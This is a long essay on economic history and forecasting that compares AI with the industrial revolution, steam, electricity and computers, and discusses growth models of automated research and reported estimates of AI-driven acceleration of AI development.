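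Douglass North and Barry Weingast gave the best-known institutional explanation. In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament gained lasting control over the crown, which could no longer easily seize property or default on its debts. Lenders responded by accepting lower interest rates on government debt, which fell from about 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s. But Clark found no matching change in returns on private investment, and productivity growth had begun almost a century before the revolution. Bouscasse and his co-authors suggest looking to earlier developments, such as the Reformation, printing and literacy, the decline of feudalism, and wider trade. Institutions may still have helped growth to continue. The institutional explanation also implies that the first industrial revolution depended on political struggles that could have gone the other way, although other countries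 can copy a success.

Explanations based on population, such as those of Kremer and of Galor and Weil, imply that an industrial revolution was almost inevitable somewhere. England's population can't explain the timing, because it was about the same in 1630 as in 1300. But world population grew by about half between 1300 and 1600 in Kremer's series, and ideas spread between countries. These models are weakest at explaining why the revolution began in Britain, since China had far more people.

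Some of these accounts are compatible because they answer different questions. Coal could explain why Britain industrialised first, while the growth of knowledge and population explains why some country industrialised within a few centuries of when Britain did. The question of timing matters more for forecasting, but it is harder to test. Farming began independently in many places, which suggests that it was likely once conditions allowed. Industry began once and spread quickly by imitation, so nobody can know when, or whether, another region would have industrialised independently.

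### What people at the time expected

Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year Watt's first commercial engines started work. He thought a country would eventually acquire all the wealth its soil, climate and position allowed, after which wages and profits would both be low. David Ricardo explained in 1817 how this would happen. A growing population would push farmers onto worse land, food would become more expensive, and wages would have to rise to cover it. Landlords would collect higher rents while profits fell, until nobody had a reason to invest. John Stuart Mill still thought in 1848 that this stationary state was always near.

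Their theory described the past well. In the model of Bouscasse and his co-authors, even modest productivity growth can keep wages well above their usual level for centuries, until population catches up. Holland and Song China had golden ages of this sort. Britain differed because land was becoming less important. Bouscasse and his co-authors estimate that productivity growth of 6% a decade would eventually have quadrupled wages in the old economy but raised them 19-fold in the economy of 1860, even if birth rates had kept responding to income as before. No one could have predicted from the growth rate alone which of these outcomes to expect.

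A few contemporaries did expect lasting growth. In 1830 the historian Thomas Macaulay suggested that 50 million people might live in the British Isles a century later, better fed, clothed and housed than people in his own day, and that every house might have machines not yet invented. He added that many readers would think this prediction insane. The actual population a century later was about 49 million. Economists who now expect steady growth may be making the same mistake as Ricardo, but his mistake isn't evidence that any particular forecast of acceleration is right.

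### Workers and latecomers

The same wave of inventions could enrich a trade and then ruin it. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) gives the example of hand-loom weavers. The spinning jenny made yarn cheaper, people bought more cloth, and weavers' wages rose. Then manufacturers mechanised weaving too. In Manchester, Friedrich Engels found weavers working 18 hours a day for collapsing pay.

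Allen named the decades in which output per worker rose while real wages stagnated "Engels' pause", and Carl Benedikt Frey has used them as a warning about AI. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, checked the figures and found a smaller gap:

| Estimate | Period | Output per worker | Real earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey, citing Allen | 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
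| The same method, as corrected by Crafts | 1780–1840 | +39% | +18% |
| Crafts, with newer national accounts | 1770–1820 | +16% | +12% |

Two other wage series show real earnings rising by 35% and 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, which would leave little or no gap, but Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them.

He also disputes that workers' share of national income fell. Calculating that share means comparing wages with the prices of what the country produced, not of what workers bought. This matters because cotton cloth and other exports were getting cheaper much faster than the goods workers bought. On this basis, labour's share rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas Allen estimated that it fell to 44.4%. The share of profits did rise, from 17.2% in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but mostly at the expense of landlords.

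To explain the slow rise in wages, Crafts and Bouscasse's team both emphasise population growth, which rose from 0.36% a year before 1770 to 1.13% over the next fifty years. Crafts calculates that under earlier conditions this faster growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter, so a rise of 12% was a good result. Engels' pause is therefore a poor precedent for machines taking income from workers as a whole, but it remains a good one for machines destroying the livelihood of a particular group, whose losses don't show up in a national average.

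The gap between countries grew for much longer. On Maddison's figures, income per person almost tripled in Britain between 1820 and 1913, while it rose by about a quarter in India and fell slightly in China. The average Briton's income went from three times the average Indian's to seven times. Paul Bairoch estimated that India and China together made more than half of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 and less than a tenth in 1900. Historians disagree about how much of this shift was due to colonial rule and how much to competition from machine-made goods, but an industrial lead of a few decades was enough to change which countries held power over others.

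### What carries over to AI

The industrial revolution is the best evidence that growth can rise many times over and stay higher. No earlier burst of growth at a similar rate lasted as long as modern growth has in the leading economies. The industrial revolution also shows that a transition can start in a small part of one economy. National productivity grew by only 0.19% a year while cotton mills were multiplying, so weak national figures today don't rule out that AI has started a similar transition, though they aren't evidence that it has.

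The precedent is much less informative about speed. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) roughly plots world output against its doubling time, and the industrial revolution falls almost exactly on trend. Under Roodman's model, however, nineteenth-century growth was surprisingly fast. Crawford, in *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, notes that inventors built steam engines in the early 1700s, yet horses still did most of the ploughing until the early 1900s. He expects AI to take decades to transform most of the economy, because people have to begin any transition with the tools and habits of the previous age. That expectation is sensible for the early stages, but it would be less reliable if AI systems took over the work of adapting businesses to AI.

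The history of the eighteenth century also cannot show that AI belongs in the same class as steam-powered industry. Crawford calls AI the best candidate for a fourth age after the stone, agricultural and industrial ages, with sustained growth of 10% a year or more. Kishtainy also thinks a fourth revolution may be under way, but his first three are steam, electricity and computing. Electricity and computers changed daily life without multiplying the growth rate, so AI could match them and still fall far short of Karnofsky's definition. Land is a more useful comparison, because it stopped limiting production in Britain after 1760. If AI is as large a change as steam-powered industry, labour should stop limiting production too, and economists could look for this directly.

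### Whether anyone could have steered it

Garfinkel has raised a different objection, notably in a 2018 talk called *How Sure Are We About This AI Stuff?* Even if someone in England in 1780 had foreseen how important industry would become, it is hard to name anything they could have done to improve the long-run outcome. An event can matter enormously without giving people at the start much influence over it, and the case for working on AI now requires both importance and early influence.

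British governments tried to control the spread of industry by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting the export of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater memorised the design of Arkwright's machines, emigrated anyway in 1789, and helped set up a successful water-powered cotton mill in Rhode Island. Parliament had more success with narrower aims. In 1812 it made breaking certain textile machines a capital crime, which protected factory owners, and in 1833 it barred most textile mills from employing children under nine. Such laws changed who gained and who suffered from industrialisation, but it is much less clear that they changed its eventual outcome.

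The usual reply is that AI's developers know what they are attempting. Crawford cites Sam Altman of OpenAI, who writes of an "intelligence age", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who predicts a "country of geniuses in a data center". No mill owner of 1780 had comparable plans. Crawford adds that AI will not automatically increase people's control over their lives, and that people have to build for that future. Kishtainy points out that governments now have economic policy tools they lacked in the early nineteenth century, though for now they leave most choices about AI to companies.

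This answers the part of Garfinkel's objection about ignorance, but it is a weaker answer to the part about competition. Britain's export controls failed because other countries wanted the machines and skilled workers could earn more by leaving, not because ministers underestimated the machines' value. Steering AI would likewise require governments or companies to restrain rivals as well as themselves. Fewer organisations would have to agree than in 1780, which is an advantage, because training a leading AI system takes far more money and equipment than building a spinning jenny did. But copying a trained system is much easier than building a mill.

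## Steam, electricity and computers as precedents

Comparing AI with farming or industrialisation assumes that it could change the world as much as they did. Many economists instead compare it with steam power, electricity and computers. If its effects are on the same scale as theirs, AI could be very important without being transformative in Karnofsky's sense.

### General-purpose technologies

In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described inventions like steam engines, electric motors and computers as general-purpose technologies and gave three tests for them. People use the technology in many sectors, it keeps improving for a long time, and it makes invention in those sectors more productive. Kishtainy contrasts such technologies with a better bread oven, which helps only bakers. Electric motors cut factories' energy bills and also let engineers design better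 factories.

Economists do not agree on how many general purpose technologies there have been. Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw used similar criteria to draw up a long list. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) mentions eleven examples from it: the waterwheel, steam, electricity, the internal combustion engine, railways, motor vehicles, lasers, the internet, the factory system, mass production and flexible manufacturing. David and Wright worry that history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions, and suggest that some are branches of others.

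*AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) also classes AI as a general-purpose technology, and it is hard to disagree. But if lasers and electricity both qualify, the label gives little idea of how large AI's effect will be. The individual cases are more useful for judging that.

### Steam

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam engines and railways added to the growth of output per worker in Britain. He compared the results with American figures for computers, software and communications equipment, which Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel had calculated in much the same way:

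| Technology | Period | Percentage points added to annual growth in labour productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computers and communications, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Each figure counts both the growth from giving workers more of the new equipment and the growth from the technology itself becoming cheaper or better. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the yearly cost of one steam horsepower in a textile mill fell from £7.9 to £4.0, in 1900 prices. British firms had about 9.66 million steam horsepower by the end of the period, so they saved about £38 million a year, or 1.84% of national output. Spread over forty years, that is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year. Additional engines contributed another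 0.09 points and railways 0.07, for a total of 0.21 points.

Steam contributed so little before 1830 because little steam power was in use. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but six decades later steam supplied only as much power as water did, and steam engines made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock. Watt's engines worked at low pressure and used a lot of coal. High-pressure engines became worthwhile in textile mills only from the 1840s, because they needed better boilers. By the early twentieth century, engines needed about a sixth as much coal as Watt's for the same power. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any.

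These figures leave out indirect benefits, such as those factories gained from clustering in cities. Crafts thinks such benefits were negligible before 1850, partly because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power. The benefits may have been much larger after that, which would raise the late peak without moving it earlier. The figures also don't measure how much slower Britain would have grown without steam, since investors would have put their money into something else.

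Crafts concludes that steam was never important enough to explain British growth in the nineteenth century. This weakens the common argument that steam caused the industrial revolution and AI could play a similar role today.

### Electricity

Electric motors drove less than 5% of American factory machinery in 1899, according to David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. They drove just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Devine (1983) points out that 1929 was 45 years after their first use in a factory.

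In a steam-powered factory, rotating shafts and belts carried power from the engine to the machines. When factory owners first bought electric motors, they mostly used them to turn sections of the same shafts, with each motor driving a group of machines. This saved little, and scrapping a working factory to get a better layout was rarely worth the cost.

In the 1920s, firms built many new factories in which each machine had its own motor. This let engineers arrange machines in the order materials passed through them, usually on a single floor. The buildings could be lighter because their walls no longer had to support overhead shafts. Workers could also change one department without shutting down the rest.

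Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries.

David and Wright credit rising wages as well as electricity. Regional power companies had made electricity much cheaper, and real industrial wages were 50–70% higher than a decade earlier, partly because mass immigration from Europe had ended. Employers therefore had good reason to reorganise work and keep experienced staff. The gains were smaller outside manufacturing. Total factor productivity in the whole private economy rose by about 22% over the decade, or 2% a year.

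### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American labour productivity grew by only 1.36% a year from 1974 to 1990. Growth then rose from 1.54% a year in 1991–1995 to 2.43% in 1996–2001. The contribution of computers and communications to growth rose by 0.92 percentage points between the last two periods, slightly more than the whole increase.

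Crafts thinks Solow's remark reflects unrealistic expectations. Computers already accounted for half of American productivity growth in 1974–1990, and steam never added as much. American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, which exaggerates the difference from steam, but he roughly estimates that the effect is less than 0.2 percentage points. The major gains from steam came about 80 years after Watt's engine, and those from electricity about 40 years after the first commercial power stations.

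According to *The Agentic Economy* (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain such delays by arguing that firms must redesign processes, reorganise jobs and build up intangible assets before the gains become visible. Productivity can look weak while firms do this.

### Two per cent throughout

According to Davidson's figures, income per person in frontier economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900. That period includes nearly all of factory electrification and the whole history of electronic computing.

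The record of steam, electricity and computers is the strongest historical argument against expecting a jump in growth from AI. The figures for this period are far better than those for premodern population, and computers resemble AI much more than the first farms do. When each technology arrived, people could have given good reasons to expect permanently faster growth, and they would have been wrong.

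Economies may need new general-purpose technologies just to keep growing at the same rate. In the theory Crafts describes, a technology adds more to growth as firms learn to use it, then less as they run out of new uses. On that view, AI would add to growth as the contribution from computers fades, helping to keep growth near 2%.

But growth varied around its steady average. David and Wright identify a high-growth era that began in the 1920s and ended in the 1970s, so electricity may have had a larger effect than the century's average suggests. People also continued to do most jobs and nearly all of the inventing after electricity and computers spread. Steady growth under those conditions is weaker evidence about an economy in which machines could do both.

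### AI as "normal technology"

The best-known case for placing AI in this class is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and they expect AI to have profound effects, but over decades.

They distinguish the invention of AI methods, such as large language models, from the development of products that use them. People and firms then have to adopt those products, and widespread use may require new habits, kinds of organisation and laws. They argue that AI methods can improve very quickly, but the later steps can go only as fast as people and institutions change.

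AlphaZero took a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any person. Self-driving cars also improve through repeated practice and software updates, but this took more than two decades because each round of testing on real roads had to be safe. Much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, so developers may have to repeat the learning process in each industry or even each firm.

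The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety problems like this, and the regulation that follows, to keep adoption slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

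A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), stresses that it does not predict an end to technical progress. Whether a new model is disappointing or impressive is therefore not evidence for or against its view. This position is consistent, but it means that benchmark scores can't settle the dispute. The evidence has to come from how quickly people put AI to use and what happens when they do.

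### Whether AI could shorten the delays

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, oliviahelens thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But she argues that gradual early effects don't show that AI is the same kind of technology as electricity or computers, since the industrial revolution began slowly too.

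Another reply is that AI could help with its own adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the view that advanced systems could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that hold up their deployment. Electric motors could not redesign a factory, so people had to find better layouts by trial and error. If AI systems could do the equivalent work, the 40-year delay for electricity would be a poor guide to how long AI adoption would take. Settling legal liability and getting regulatory approval would still take time, however capable the systems were.

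Faster adoption alone would not change the long-run growth rate. Suppose a technology eventually raises productivity by 20%. If firms take 40 years to adopt it fully, it raises annual growth by a little under 0.5 percentage points. If they take ten years, it raises annual growth by about 1.8 percentage points. In both cases the boost ends once adoption is complete, and the total gain is the same 20%.

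AI would cause a lasting acceleration only if it kept producing new ideas faster than people do now. Kishtainy calls AI a new "method of invention", which suggests it could do more than make existing work cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that new knowledge often requires experiments on people or organisations, as with drugs and economic policy, and that societies won't and shouldn't let developers scale these up quickly. Their argument is convincing for medicine and policy, but much less so for mathematics or software, where a computer can check many results without such experiments.

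### What the adoption figures can show

Generative AI spread quickly. In August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market products, 40% of American adults used it, whereas personal computers had taken three years to reach 20%. But computers were expensive, while chatbots could be free, and most people used AI only occasionally. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that it assisted with between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours, raising labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%.

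Spread over two years, that would be about 0.06 to 0.44 percentage points a year. The top of the range is slightly higher than steam's peak contribution, and the bottom is close to what stationary steam engines added in the 1830s and 1840s. So even the cautious estimate was large for such a new technology. The estimate is too old to show how much people rely on AI in 2026.

Widespread but shallow use of AI resembles the early years of electric motors, when factory owners attached them to the old shafts built for steam engines. Narayanan and Kapoor give another example in their guide: almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Little prevented people from using the better models, but most had not changed their habits.

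Adoption also varies greatly between sectors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years. Medical AI that matches human diagnostic accuracy in research often needs another three to five years for approval, integration into clinics and training. Adoption in programming has been about as fast as that of computers, or faster. Medicine looks more like electrification, because institutions must change before the technology is useful, though the delay has so far been much shorter than the 40 years for electricity.

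Kishtainy described AI's contribution to productivity in late 2025 as modest. That is consistent with AI being at a stage like electricity's in 1900, being in the early stages of a much larger change, or never mattering much.

Other common measures have similar problems. Almost every firm could use AI without reorganising its work, so the share of firms using it shows only that adoption has begun. Profits are ambiguous too, because competition can force firms to pass savings on to customers.

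Software is a better place to look because programmers adopted AI early. If they produce far more code but release only slightly more software, and people don't use more of it, then something other than writing code is limiting output. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this pattern in many industries, because earlier technologies have already sped up the tasks that were easiest to improve. If finished software increased as fast as code, and people used it, that would be strong evidence against their argument, at least in software.

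### What would separate the two classes

A productivity boom alone would not make AI comparable to farming or industry. Productivity grew exceptionally fast in American manufacturing in the 1920s, and computers sped up productivity growth across the whole economy in the late 1990s, but growth in income per person at the frontier stayed near 2% over the long run. Growth of 5% a year that lasted well over a decade and was still rising would be very hard to reconcile with these precedents.

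*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes five tests that could give an earlier answer. AI would count as a continuation of past technologies if simple trends still predict its performance, people still direct its improvement, and audits still reduce its harms. Computing power, energy and data would also have to keep limiting it, and labour markets, schools and laws would have to adapt within years rather than be overwhelmed within months.

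Predictability is the weakest of these tests for questions about growth, because growth can follow a smooth curve and still accelerate enormously. The limits on resources and the pace of adaptation are more informative. Computers became much cheaper for decades, but most production still needed people. If output kept rising rapidly in sector after sector where firms had stopped adding workers, AI would be removing a limit that computers left in place.

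Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, in which each system helps build a better one. They still don't expect this to produce superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system. Hospitals would be a better place to test that claim than software companies. If the time between a successful medical trial and routine use shrank from years to months, without regulators simply lowering their standards, AI would be overcoming the kind of institutional delay their argument depends on.

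## What AI would change in models of long-run growth

The demographic transition broke the old feedback between output, population and ideas. AI could restore it in another form, because a rich society can buy more machines even if its families have few children. If those machines can do research, more output again leads to more ideas.

### When machines do the research

Growth economists often describe the production of ideas with the equation

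$$\frac{dA}{dt} = L^{\lambda}A^{\phi}$$

where *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the number of researchers. This is Kremer's equation for invention, with researchers instead of the whole population and *λ* in place of his *ψ*. As before, if *φ* is below 1, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth.

Now suppose that machines can do everything researchers do, while a fixed number of people produce all other goods. Output then rises in proportion to technology. If society spends a constant share of output on machine researchers, and their price doesn't change, their number also rises in proportion to technology. Writing *L* = *hA*, with *h* constant, and dividing by *A* gives technology's growth rate:

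$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = h^{\lambda}A^{\lambda+\phi-1}$$

Growth accelerates if *λ* + *φ* is above 1. Economists often write this condition as *r* > 1, where *r* = *λ*/(1 − *φ*) is the return to research. When growth is steady, *r* is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. Ideas can therefore get harder to find while growth accelerates, as long as the number of researchers rises fast enough to compensate.

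Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Bloom's figures for the American economy, with *λ* at 1 and 1 − *φ* at 3.1, give an *r* of about 0.3. Each doubling of technology would cut its growth rate by 77%, even with machine researchers. For AI software, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses averages of 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for 1 − *φ*, which give an *r* of about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality would raise the growth rate by 31%, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. In the paper's model, the number of researchers grows because better software lets a company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips.

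Under Bloom's estimate, then, automating research alone would not make the whole economy accelerate. Automating all other work as well could. Let natural resources have a share *ℓ* in production, and suppose firms add machines until the output per machine only just covers its cost. This is Kremer's Malthusian economy with machines in place of people. The number of machines is proportional to *A*<sup>1/*ℓ*</sup>, and if a constant fraction of them do research, growth accelerates when

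$$\lambda > \ell\,(1-\phi)$$

With Bloom's estimate, the right side is 0.31 when *ℓ* is 0.1, so growth accelerates. When *ℓ* is one-third, the right side is 1.03, so growth slows very slightly. The degree to which land, minerals and energy limit production matters as much in this economy as it did in a farming one.

### Davidson's case for explosive growth

Davidson based his 2021 case partly on this restored feedback, but he also made an argument that doesn't depend on ancient data. He took models that economists had designed to explain steady modern growth and let machines replace workers in them. In the original models, each additional machine adds less output than the one before because the same workers have to run more machines. Machines that need no workers remove that limit. More capital then produces more output, which funds more capital, and most of the altered models predict explosive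 growth.

Davidson was checking forecasts such as Cotra's, which put the chance of AI that makes the world economy grow by 20–30% a year at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. The economists in the survey he cites expected income per person to grow by 2.1% a year on average, and a distribution fitted to their answers gives explosive growth far less than a 1% chance. Davidson found no good economic reason to dismiss estimates like Cotra's, but he also considered stagnation highly plausible, because slower population growth will probably mean slower growth in the number of researchers. These forecasts date from 2021 or earlier, when no AI system could carry out a research project.

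One objection he considered was that no part of the economy showed explosive growth. He found some objections partly convincing, including that a few tasks might be hard to automate and so hold back everything else.

### Tasks that resist automation

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed this last objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In their model, production requires many tasks, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another.

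Suppose a product takes ten hours of work, and machines could do the tasks that fill nine of those hours. If the machines are a hundred times as fast as people, the product takes 1.09 hours, and the same workers can make about nine times as many. Even if the machines were infinitely fast and cost nothing, the product would still take one hour, so output could rise at most tenfold.

Output can grow beyond this limit only if machines take over part of the remaining hour. If they take over nine-tenths of it, output can rise tenfold again. Growth therefore depends much more on how quickly automation spreads to new tasks than on how good machines become at the old ones. This helps explain why growth stayed steady through a century of automation. As farming and manufacturing became more productive, people spent a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on services that were harder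 to automate.

A bounded gain can still be enormous. If output rises tenfold over thirty years, it grows 8% a year. Over ten years, the same rise requires annual growth of about 26%, close to Davidson's threshold. The bottleneck determines when such a boom ends, which may be only after the economy has changed radically.

Charles Jones has since studied these "weak links" with Christopher Tonetti, using a model fitted to past American automation. Growth accelerates slowly in their model, with output 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. This result assumes that the tasks left to people stay about as hard to replace as they have been, which is reasonable for most technologies, but AI developers are trying to make those tasks easier to replace.

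Research has weak links too. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI training process with two parts, each initially using half the computing power. Even if one part came to need no computing power, overall efficiency would only double. Progress would speed up for a while, then stall unless AI also improved the other part. They expect the early gains to come where answers are easy to check, such as making existing programs run faster, rather than in designing new kinds of AI system.

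### Looking for substitution in economic data

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that the economy was already approaching a singularity, meaning a sharp and lasting acceleration of growth. He argued that the answer depends on how well information can replace ordinary inputs. If it is a good substitute, people should spend a rising share of their income on it as it gets cheaper, capital's share of income should rise, and productivity should grow faster. Most of his tests were negative, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

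Nordhaus's data predate AI systems that can write most of a company's software, so his results are better evidence about earlier computers than about current AI. Some of his measures would also be hard to interpret now. The world's stock of AI chips has been doubling about every seven months, but Cunningham and colleagues note that much of AI companies' spending depends more on expected future profit than on current revenue. A rising share of investment in computing could therefore reflect a belief in substitution before any substitution occurs. Belief alone would be less likely to change productivity or the division of income between labour and capital.

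In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined nine objections, including regulation, physical bottlenecks and slow automation, to the claim that AI could make growth about ten times as fast. They thought most of the objections were unlikely to be decisive, but regulation and physical bottlenecks remained open questions for them. They considered explosive growth plausible if AI could replace human labour across the economy, but did not think high confidence in it was justified. Their conclusion, like Davidson's, is mostly about what would follow if AI replaced labour this broadly, and less about whether it will.

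### Thorstad's doubts about sustained acceleration

*Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher Thorstad, criticises the related claim that self-improving AI would quickly become far more intelligent than people. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but objects to what supporters of the claim assume about how its intelligence would grow after that.

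Those assumptions are very strong. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Under exponential growth, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years even if intelligence doubled every two years. Thorstad argues that supporters must show that growth would stay fast while intelligence multiplied many times over, and that recent growth can't establish this. As a warning, he cites world population, which grew hyperbolically for a time and then slowed.

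He also points to falling returns in research. In the 1950s, every billion inflation-adjusted dollars spent on drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet crop yields grew more slowly. Computer chips kept improving at the same pace from 1971 to 2014 only because research effort rose eighteenfold.

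The chip figures support his point that ideas get harder to find, but they don't show that a feedback loop would fail. Capacity that doubles every two years doubles between 21 and 22 times in that period, while research effort, which rose eighteenfold, doubled just over four times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of capacity, which makes *r* about 5. Part of that effort was equipment rather than people, so the figure for labour alone would be lower. Even so, chip research could have accelerated if better chips had supplied proportionally more researchers. Drug research, by contrast, looks like a field where even a very large automated workforce might struggle.

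Thorstad's objection to extrapolation is harder to answer. The value of *r* can be above 1 for a while and then fall, and Chan and colleagues accept that it must eventually fall as AI approaches physical limits. Nobody knows how much progress would happen before then.

### Whether AI research already sustains itself

People could observe the new feedback first in AI research, because AI companies can use a better system in their own work almost immediately. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would show self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it would keep speeding up even if the supply of people and computing stopped growing.

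They measure AI systems with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results on one scale. In their data, algorithmic efficiency and research effort each roughly tripled every year, so *r* is about 1. A tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to the index. The loop sustains itself only if those 15 points raise research effort about tenfold, or roughly 15% per point.

To see how close this threshold was, Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for programmers. Anthropic's employees later estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. They think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, so the true gain per point was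 probably lower. But they expect the gain per point to be rising, because more capable models are useful for more of the work.

Their conclusion also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. They list several estimates. Keeping their other assumptions, each gives a different threshold:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research (*r*) | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
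|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (large training runs) | 0.8 | about 18% |
| 3 times (their choice) | 1.0 | about 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.1 | about 13% |
| 10 times (all stages, a 2026 estimate) | 2.1 | about 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI says the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models grew 100-fold in six months. Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note on the paper for METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and assesses their risks. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

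Chan and colleagues are more worried about what comes next. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and senior figures at AI companies, such as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The group agrees that AI had not yet reached the threshold, but thinks newer systems are probably approaching it. It expects AI to automate most AI research within a few years.

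One estimate of the potential size of an automated workforce is based on how much text AI systems can generate. OpenAI can produce about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of words, each day. An AI system uses roughly 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to a working day, so the company could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than current ones.

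If such systems fully automated the work, and the average values of *λ* and *φ* still held, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But the estimates of *r* behind those averages are very uncertain. The central values for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, and two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1. If *r* were 0.73, the bottom of one interval, and 1 − *φ* were still 1.01, each doubling would take about 21% longer than the last.

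The estimates may also be too high. Computing power grew rapidly over the period they cover, so some gains credited to better ideas may have depended on larger machines. Nobody yet knows whether researchers need bigger experiments as AI systems get bigger. If they do, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. Long training runs are another limit, since some take three months or more regardless of how many researchers there are.

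### What Anthropic's figures measure

In *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Campbell (2026) reports a company figure of 26% from September. Chan and colleagues describe it as the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, and say it was 1% in March. The rise is large, but the figure is self-reported and doesn't show how much faster research became. If AI led a quarter of the work but people still waited just as long for experiments to finish, progress might hardly speed up.

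The company was more cautious about speed. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below two. In that version, the company said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that it might plausibly have passed a factor of two overall.

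METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. Most of the benefit came from AI assisting human researchers.

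This is better evidence than a company's own announcement, but it isn't fully independent. The scores came from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, which covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement on other tasks. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends this decision and says the redacted details might help competitors speed up too, but he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

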